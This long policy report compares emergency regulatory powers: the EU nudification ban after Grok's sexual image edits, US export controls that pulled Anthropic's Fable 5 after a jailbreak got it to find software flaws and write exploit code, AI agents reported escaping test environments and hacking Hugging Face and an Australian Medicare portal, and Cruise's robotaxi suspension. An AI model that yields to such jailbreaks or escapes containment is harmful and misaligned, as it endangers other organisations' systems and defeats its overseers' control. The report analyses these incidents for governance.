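Platforms can reduce the repeated work by using *hashes*, short codes that software generates from images. A platform compares the hash of each new upload with the hashes of images already identified as abusive, and can block a match before anyone sees it. PhotoDNA does this for child sexual abuse material. StopNCII lets adults create a hash of an intimate image on their own device and share only the hash with participating companies, so the companies don't need to receive the picture.

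This would address a problem Li and colleagues noticed while preparing their test. When they reported one copy of a picture under copyright law, X left an identical copy online, even when the same account had posted both. The FTC now tells platforms to remove duplicates too, and platforms can find them easily with a hash. One report can then protect the victim from many later uploads, potentially on several platforms.

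Hash matching works only for images that someone has already identified. Each picture Grok made was new, so its hash was not on any list when Grok posted it. Matching would have reduced reposts, which continue to cause harm after the feature stops, but it would have done almost nothing to reduce the number of new images each day.

Small edits can also defeat hash matching. An exact hash changes completely if someone crops a picture or adds a border. *Perceptual hashing* helps by giving similar codes to pictures that look alike, but Li and colleagues note that people can still alter an image enough to get past it. A platform could accept looser matches, but it would make more mistakes. Those mistakes could be especially awkward with AI edits, since a fake may differ from the innocent original only in the clothing, and a loose match might block the victim's own holiday photograph.

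### The EU ban on nudification tools

A ban on the tool is meant to prevent people from making the images. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

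A general image editor can be misused in this way even if its developer never intended it, so the law limits when a company is liable. It bans a company from putting a system on the market if the system's intended purpose is to make such material, which should be easy to show for a website that advertises undressing. The ban also applies if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. This second condition does not cover a system if a user would have to make significant technical changes to it first.

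For a product like Grok, most of the argument would be about the second situation. The regulation's preamble says that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. To prove a breach, an authority would have to examine the filters and compare them with what other companies use. The Commission has taken so long over the same kind of question under the Digital Services Act. The ban therefore makes a long investigation unnecessary mainly for tools openly made for abuse.

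The ban would also not have covered much of what Grok posted on X. Its preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if their intimate parts are not visible, and it mentions clothing try-on apps as a lawful use. An edit that put a colleague in a bikini would usually be outside the ban. The full nudity that AI Forensics found on Grok's app and website in January would be much more likely to breach the ban, provided the people shown were identifiable and had not consented.

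The ban on *use* applies only to "deployers" who use a system to make prohibited material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would normally fall under criminal law instead.

### Eleven months from scandal to ban

The EU acted quickly by its own standards because a suitable bill was already under way. The Commission had proposed simplifying the AI Act on 19 November 2025, before the edit button appeared. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a ban to its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament added an equivalent one. Parliament wanted to exempt systems with effective safety measures, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the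 final text contains a more detailed version of that idea.

The institutions reached a political agreement on 7 May, 129 days after the date CCDH gives for the edit button's launch. The prohibitions applied from 2 December, 209 days after the agreement, to allow for formal approval, publication and time for companies to prepare. The Council approved the text on 29 June, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), and ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that it entered into force on 27 July. Without the final preparation period, the ban would have started about four months earlier, but still nearly seven months after the launch.

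A new law could not have stopped this surge, but it can help with the next one because the Commission will not have to argue from general duties about risk. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission enforces it against AI systems built into very large platforms such as X. However, according to the preamble, the examination of such a system starts with the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. If that slows the Commission down as much as it has in the existing Grok case, the ban may not make enforcement much faster.

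Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. This argument is strong for Grok on X, because the Commission already had the power in January to order interim measures. It is weaker for small nudification sites and standalone apps, which the Digital Services Act's risk duties do not cover.

### California's demand to xAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used existing law to act quickly against xAI. He announced an investigation on 14 January 2026 and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later, 18 days after the launch date given by CCDH. In the letter, he told xAI to stop creating and distributing non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, and asked it to confirm within five days that it was taking steps to do so. He relied on state laws about fake sexual images, child abuse material and unfair business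 practices.

These laws let Bonta send his demand directly to the company that made the images, without waiting for victims to report each image. The demand could also cover images made in Grok's own app, which Ofcom's investigation could not cover. Since the start of 2026, California law had also allowed public prosecutors to sue companies that knowingly help others make or spread such images.

But a cease-and-desist letter is only a warning. If xAI had refused, Bonta would have had to ask a court for an injunction, much as Ofcom must for a business disruption measure. The letter also arrived two days after X announced its second restriction, so it cannot have caused either of X's January changes. The investigation was announced on the same day as the second restriction and at most added to the pressure on X.

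### Wrongful removals and false notices

A short deadline encourages platforms to remove lawful material. Under the Take It Down Act, ignoring a valid request can cost a platform $53,088. Wrongly removing a picture costs very little because, as the law firm ZwillGen explains, the Act protects platforms that follow the process from claims over removals, even if the material turns out to be lawful. If a platform thinks a request has a 1% chance of being valid, the expected penalty for ignoring it is about $530. The actual figure is lower because the FTC will not pursue every case, but removal will usually be the safer choice.

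Someone could exploit this to remove a journalist's photograph or a rival performer's lawful adult content. There are no good public figures yet on how often this happens under the Act. Li warned Hindi of "collateral damage" from a law that requires fast removals. The researchers' own test gives some reason for concern, because X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group at the request of fictitious women with randomly generated addresses. Those requests were harmless, but they show that someone can use a false identity in a fast legal process and succeed.

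A platform can restore a lawful picture but cannot undo the spread of a fake nude, which is a good reason to remove first. The person who posted the picture should still be able to object afterwards. Under US copyright law, someone whose material is removed can send a counter-notice, and the platform normally restores the material within about two weeks unless the copyright owner sues.

Copying that procedure exactly would be a mistake, because few victims could afford to sue and many would not want the person who posted the image to learn their name. Instead, while the image stays offline, an independent reviewer could hear the objection and keep the victim's identity confidential. Australia's system is closer to this, since an official examines the complaint and a tribunal can review the decision. Adding such a review in the US would not lengthen the 48-hour deadline.

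Bans on tools raise a different free speech problem, because they can restrict software that people also use lawfully. Minnesota passed its own nudification ban in 2026, and xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns both Grok's images and nudification apps but argues that the law is far too broad. If the court agrees and blocks the ban, it will protect nobody, and the time Minnesota spent on it will have been wasted.

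In Europe, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies automated systems, raised similar concerns during negotiations over the EU ban. It wanted the law to apply only to systems without adequate safeguards, to exclude pictures of people who are not real, and to avoid side effects for open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and modify. The final text largely meets the first two requests. On open source, the preamble says only that corrective measures must be reasonable given how a developer releases the system. A developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so it is unclear what the law requires if someone later finds a way around the model's safeguards.

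## Withdrawing a whole model: US export controls and the EU AI Act

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its two most advanced AI models, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter that led it to withdraw them from customers everywhere. Even Brazil's data protection authority had taken six days to restrain Meta. The models returned on 1 July. A month later the European Commission gained the power to restrict AI models, but it must normally give a company reasons and a hearing first.

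### Three days from release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests.

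On Thursday evening, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called, and that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but did not describe the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

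The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, whom the order allowed to use them. Allied countries also lost access, which weakened their cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

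Anthropic had a few hours of phone calls but no formal hearing. A source close to the company said it had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had also worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Officials could therefore have raised general doubts earlier, although they apparently did not know of this jailbreak until Thursday.

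### The legal instrument

Freifeld (2026) reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that the stated reason was an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. The letter contained no evidence of this risk.

The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model before.

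The letter seems to have gone further than the rule it cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner in the US counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not its *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. The department has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on a huge number of the first model's answers.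 Harvard Law Review finds this argument unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners in the US exclude software in machine-readable form, even though an expert can laboriously work out the original code from it.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government: an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might itself be controlled technology. That would justify restricting dangerous answers, but would justify banning the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered remote access.

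Anthropic had few ways to test these arguments in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review, so a challenger has to rely on narrower claims, such as that the department exceeded its powers. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June, but the models were available again eight days later, and no court appears to have decided the question.

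Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked the Commerce Department what evidence it had, whether it had judged every company's models by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

### What changed before the models returned

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Some less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with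 the findings.

The government considered the jailbreak much more serious. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

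Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the department relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on releases of current and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, which gave it continuing influence over Anthropic's releases.

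### Whether such a fast order was justified

A serious jailbreak could do irreversible harm within hours. An attacker could use the model to collect flaws in the software of banks or hospitals, then exploit them long after Anthropic had withdrawn it. The company that warned officials knew the model and, as a major investor in Anthropic, had a reason not to exaggerate. Officials could not be sure within a day how serious the problem was, so it was reasonable to want a few days' pause while they found out.

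Nineteen days is harder to justify. Comparing Fable's answers with those of other models should take days at most, and if a Chinese model can find the same flaws, keeping Fable from foreigners does little to hold back a foreign army. Anthropic made the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", and the department has published nothing that contradicts this. There is no public evidence that anyone used the jailbreak in an attack. The order probably prevented little harm, although officials could not have known that on the Friday.

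Anthropic could have blocked all cybersecurity requests to Fable while it trained the new classifier. This might have given most of the protection of a full withdrawal without affecting people who used the model to write letters or analyse data. There is no sign that either side proposed this. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it.

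Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily other people could find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale could help a government decide whether to act within hours or wait for a proper test, but someone other than the model's developer would need to do the scoring.

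### Voluntary access before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

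The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary system could have gaps if major developers declined to take part. After the letter to Anthropic, declining looked risky. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

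A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But Lutnick had written on 1 July that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Miami Herald. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that companies now treat the government's requests as conditions for release because they saw what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's decision fits this explanation, although a company may also cooperate because it wants government contracts or shares the concern about hacking.

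### What the secrecy cost

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Two months later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

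Some of this may need to stay secret, since a detailed account of how a model helps with hacking could guide attackers. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the methods of assessment stayed classified. The government could similarly say what kinds of ability lead to a review, how long a review can last and how a company can appeal. De Mooy also proposes letting a company release its model once the time limit passes, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.

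Without such rules, a company can't predict whether its next model will need a review or how long it will have to wait. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says developers can do little to challenge a decision that their model is covered. The lack of rules also affects customers. About 100 organisations had early access by August, according to De Mooy, and there were no published criteria for choosing them. A bank on the list could find and fix flaws in its software weeks before a rival that wasn't on it.

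Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out a political motive. Anthropic had been in dispute with the Pentagon since February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who saw them as an attempt to hurt a company the administration dislikes. This isn't proof of retaliation, and Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. But the government could have answered the suspicion much more easily by publishing its evidence, or at least the test Anthropic had to pass. Italy's Garante also acted against ChatGPT without a hearing, but within 12 days it had set out nine conditions for OpenAI to meet.

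### The route under the EU AI Act

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on *general-purpose models*, which can perform many tasks. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask the company for documents, often after informal talks. If the documents don't show whether the company is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model through its normal interface or its source code. It can also evaluate the most capable models for *systemic risk*, a danger that could spread widely across the EU. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this evaluation with an alert. The Commission can then ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the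 model. The Act calls this a request, but a company that ignores it can be fined. A company can also offer binding commitments, as TikTok did under the Digital Services Act.

| | US letter to Anthropic | Restriction under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Breach of the Act or a systemic risk |
| Reasons given | The legal ground, without evidence | The exact grounds for the decision |
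| Hearing | No formal hearing | At least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Who loses access | Everyone, because Anthropic could not identify foreign users | Users in the EU |
| Maximum penalty | Criminal and civil penalties | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act has no separate article on interim measures for these models, but Article 94 applies the hearing rules from an EU regulation on product safety checks. In an urgent case, those rules let an authority act before hearing the company, as long as it hears the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly reviews the decision. The Commission could therefore probably restrict a model within days, though it has not yet tried. A company might argue that the Commission must evaluate the model before it can know that the matter is urgent.

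If the EU's powers had existed in June and Amazon had contacted the European Commission instead of the US government, the ordinary 10-working-day period would have ended on 26 June at the earliest. By then the Commerce Department was already letting some organisations use Mythos 5 again. The ordinary EU procedure would have been too slow for a truly dangerous jailbreak, so the Commission would have needed to use the urgent route. For the jailbreak Anthropic describes, the wait would have given the company time to show that other models could do the same.

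### Models that escape during testing

The Commission may soon use its new powers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other computer systems. By mid-October, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

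Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of the escaped agents was running on a version of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI had not yet released, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that accidentally hacks another company has acted in the real world, but this definition does not fit an accident well. The Commission would have a stronger case if the agent was running on a model already on sale, because the company's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks would then apply. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which developers know least about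 what a model will do.

### Reporting incidents to the authorities

An authority can't restrain an AI system if nobody tells it what has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Because the government didn't know about the breach for at least two months, it would hardly have mattered whether an emergency order took a day or a week.

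An incident-reporting duty requires a company to tell an authority about a problem within a fixed time of discovering it. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds deadlines, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach in June, a five-day limit would have required it to report by 5 July at the latest, at least eight weeks before the government heard of it.

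However, the reporting deadline starts to run only when the company notices the incident. In the incident involving the unreleased version of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and were on the internet unchecked for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). A reporting duty needs to be paired with internal monitoring, because otherwise a developer that watches its agents less closely will have less to report.

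The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach with minor effects might not qualify, even though an agent that gets into a health portal and does little damage could do a great deal the next time. Including such near misses would give authorities earlier warning, but they would have many more reports to read. Reports required by the EU would go to the Commission and perhaps national regulators in Europe, but not to the Australian officials who needed to secure the portal.

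In the US, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research institute LawAI has called for mandatory reports and the power to investigate serious incidents, because voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill responding to the Hugging Face break-in, would let the government shut models down. This power could have stopped the agents during those four days only if OpenAI had noticed them and told the government in time.

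## Cruise robotaxis: suspending a licence before the hearing

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless taxis in the state, and the DMV can suspend the permit immediately if the cars prove dangerous. It suspended the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, on 24 October 2023, 22 days after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise could ask for a hearing only after the order took effect.

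### What Cruise knew and what the DMV saw

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver hit a woman on a crossing, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023).

The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission. It found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, before Cruise briefed the DMV. According to Luu, a blogger who published detailed notes on the report, Cruise's engineers presented the cause internally at noon. The software let a car drive up to 100 feet to pull over after a collision, and this car stopped sooner only because it detected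 what looked like a faulty wheel sensor. Engineering and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road, and two senior executives said no. Cruise could therefore have restricted its fleet within a day, before regulators did.

The DMV says that the video it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the second movement. Cruise said it had shared the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played the full video or tried to, but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The firm could not establish which video the DMV was shown and did not interview the regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that its clients were Cruise and GM. Even on Cruise's account, its staff did not point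 out the second movement, which was the most important fact, and left officials to notice it themselves.

The DMV received the full video on 13 October, halfway through the 22 days. It had learned of the dragging from another agency and asked for better footage on 10 October. Cruise first offered to show the video by screen share, then showed a different recording, and finally uploaded the full video. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, already had a copy on 3 October, and San Francisco's police and fire departments watched it that afternoon. If these agencies had shared what they knew at once, the DMV could have acted about ten days sooner.

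The second 11 days are harder to explain. On 16 October the DMV told Cruise that it did not believe it had seen the full video at the first meeting, so officials may have spent some of this time working out whether Cruise had misled them. They could have acted without settling that, because the video already showed how the car had behaved.

### The power to suspend first

Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.42*, California's DMV normally had to give 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit, but it had to act immediately if the safety of people on the road required it. Cruise also held a deployment permit, which let it carry paying passengers, and separate rules allowed the DMV to suspend that permit immediately too.

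The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds for the suspension. Under the deployment rules, the cars were not safe for the public's operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Under the testing rules, Cruise's conduct made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and safety required an immediate suspension.

This test is much easier to meet than the ones Ofcom and the European Commission faced over Grok. The order says only that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. The DMV could act on what one car had done, without proving a defect or examining the software, and leave Cruise to show that the others were safe. Ofcom first had to gather evidence about X's precautions. The DMV's order was also easy to enforce because police could impound any driverless car operating under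 a suspended permit.

Cruise's safeguard against the immediate suspension of its deployment permit was the right to a prompt hearing. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Administrative Procedures for a Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, the holder of a deployment permit has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force meanwhile, and the company has to show why it should end. If Cruise had waited until the last day to ask, it would have had its hearing by 19 November, 26 days after the order. Cruise had weaker protection for its testing permit, because the order gave it 60 days to request a hearing but set no date for holding one.

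A hearing of this kind limits how long a mistaken suspension can last, but it is not fully independent because the DMV's director or another DMV official conducts it. Cruise halted its robotaxis across the United States instead of appealing, according to *Cruise shuts down self-driving cars due to California safety concerns*.

The suspension had no end date. To get its permits back, Cruise had to convince the DMV that it had corrected the problems. Cruise therefore had a strong reason to fix its cars, but the DMV had no deadline for judging the result.

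### The recall, the penalties and the end of the service

US carmakers do not need NHTSA's approval before they sell a new model, so the agency mostly acts after a defect appears. It opened a preliminary evaluation of Cruise on 16 October, and Cruise recalled 950 driving systems on 2 November. NHTSA had received the full video ten days before the DMV did, yet the recall came nine days after the DMV's suspension. A recall has to include a remedy, so we expect it to take longer than a suspension. Still, both agencies were responding to the same crash, and the DMV, which controlled the permits, restricted the cars first.

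Cruise also faced penalties for what it had told the authorities. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise admits submitting false report*, the company left the dragging out of its 3 October report to NHTSA and did not correct the omission in its ten-day report. It agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to certain terms. Cruise had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the state's utilities commission. The three penalties totalled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company owned by GM.

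Losing the permits did Cruise far more damage. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024 and now uses the technology in its driver-assistance system.

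The temporary suspension therefore became permanent for Cruise's service in California, without a hearing. But the suspension alone probably did not end the company. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, so it had a way to rebuild its case. Pony.AI, which lost a permit after a crash in 2021, was allowed to test again with a safety driver by late 2022. Cruise had also lost its regulators' trust, and GM eventually decided to stop funding it.

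### California's rules in 2026

In 2023 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it reluctant to act. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes incidents that August in which Cruise cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV thought a suspension too drastic and persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. The remaining cars used the same software, and one of them dragged the pedestrian less than two months later.

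New rules approved on 28 April 2026 give the DMV narrower options. It can limit the number of cars, the areas and types of road they use, or their hours, and it can require a safety driver. These restrictions can take effect immediately if there is an "imminent hazard", and the company has the same right to a hearing within 21 days.

The new rules also set a higher standard for an immediate suspension. According to the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV must now find an imminent hazard to suspend immediately over the cars' performance, whereas in 2023 it needed to find only that they were "not safe for the public's operation". Misrepresenting safety information is still a separate ground.

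Other changes address the delay in getting evidence. In 2023, the state did not require companies with a deployment permit to send crash data to the DMV, although the DMV received it anyway. These companies must now send it on the federal timetable, and the DMV can ask for camera footage and sensor records. It can shorten the deadline for answering its questions if it suspects an imminent hazard, and can suspend a company that does not respond. If these rules had applied to Cruise, the DMV could have demanded the full video on 3 October.

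City officials can now act faster. In an emergency, they can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The officials do not have to show that the cars did anything wrong. Such an order does the company little harm, which makes it easier to justify without a hearing.

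In November 2026, the DMV used its new power to restrict Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the state. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

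The DMV acted six days after the first of these incidents, compared with 22 days for Cruise, and did not wait for an injury. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the construction-zone incident involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo cars had already driven into construction zones in May, and the company had recalled its software, paused freeway rides and later resumed them. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson who said the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". As with Grok, the first fix was incomplete, and the authority had to check whether it worked.

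The narrower power made a quick decision less disruptive. Waymo was carrying more than a million passengers a month in California by September 2025, and it could keep serving them on ordinary streets. Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. The DMV has set no timetable for deciding.

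### Emergency powers in finance and aviation

Regulators in other industries have also had to stop a product before they finished studying it. The three powers below belong to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| | Test for acting | Time limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Skipping consultation is necessary or expedient to protect consumers or competition | 12 months | Ban on mass-marketing speculative mini-bonds, from January 2020 |
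| ESMA | A significant concern about investor protection or a threat to markets, which existing rules and national regulators have not adequately addressed | 3 months, renewable (as of 2018) | Ban on selling binary options to retail investors, from July 2018 |
| FAA | An emergency in air safety that requires immediate action | None | Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019 |

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) must normally consult the public before it makes a rule, which can take months. Section 138M of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA skip this step when it temporarily restricts a product. In November 2019 the FCA used this power against speculative mini-bonds, which are high-risk loans that ordinary savers make to companies. One issuer, London Capital & Finance, had collapsed that January owing about £237 million to some 11,600 investors. Even without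 a consultation, the ban still began 11 months after the collapse.

Binary options are bets on whether a price will be above or below a certain level at a set time, and most retail customers lost money on them. On 27 March 2018, ESMA agreed to ban their sale to retail investors, and the ban began on 2 July, 97 days later. ESMA renewed it three times, then let it lapse in July 2019 because most national regulators had introduced permanent bans of their own.

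The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after a crash in Ethiopia and 135 days after a similar crash in Indonesia. The two crashes killed 346 people. After the first, the FAA had told airlines how pilots should handle the fault. After the second, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, even though the FAA had certified it. A regulator that has approved a product may find it harder to accept that the product is dangerous, because that casts doubt on its own judgement. The grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had approved new pilot training.

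### Four features that make fast action safer

These systems rely on four features in different combinations, and none has all four in full. The first is *prior authorisation*, meaning a company needs permission before it starts. California licenses robotaxi companies, the FAA certifies aircraft, and financial firms need a licence, although they can usually launch a new product without separate approval. Authorisation gives the regulator something it can withdraw quickly, and information about the company and its product before anything goes wrong.

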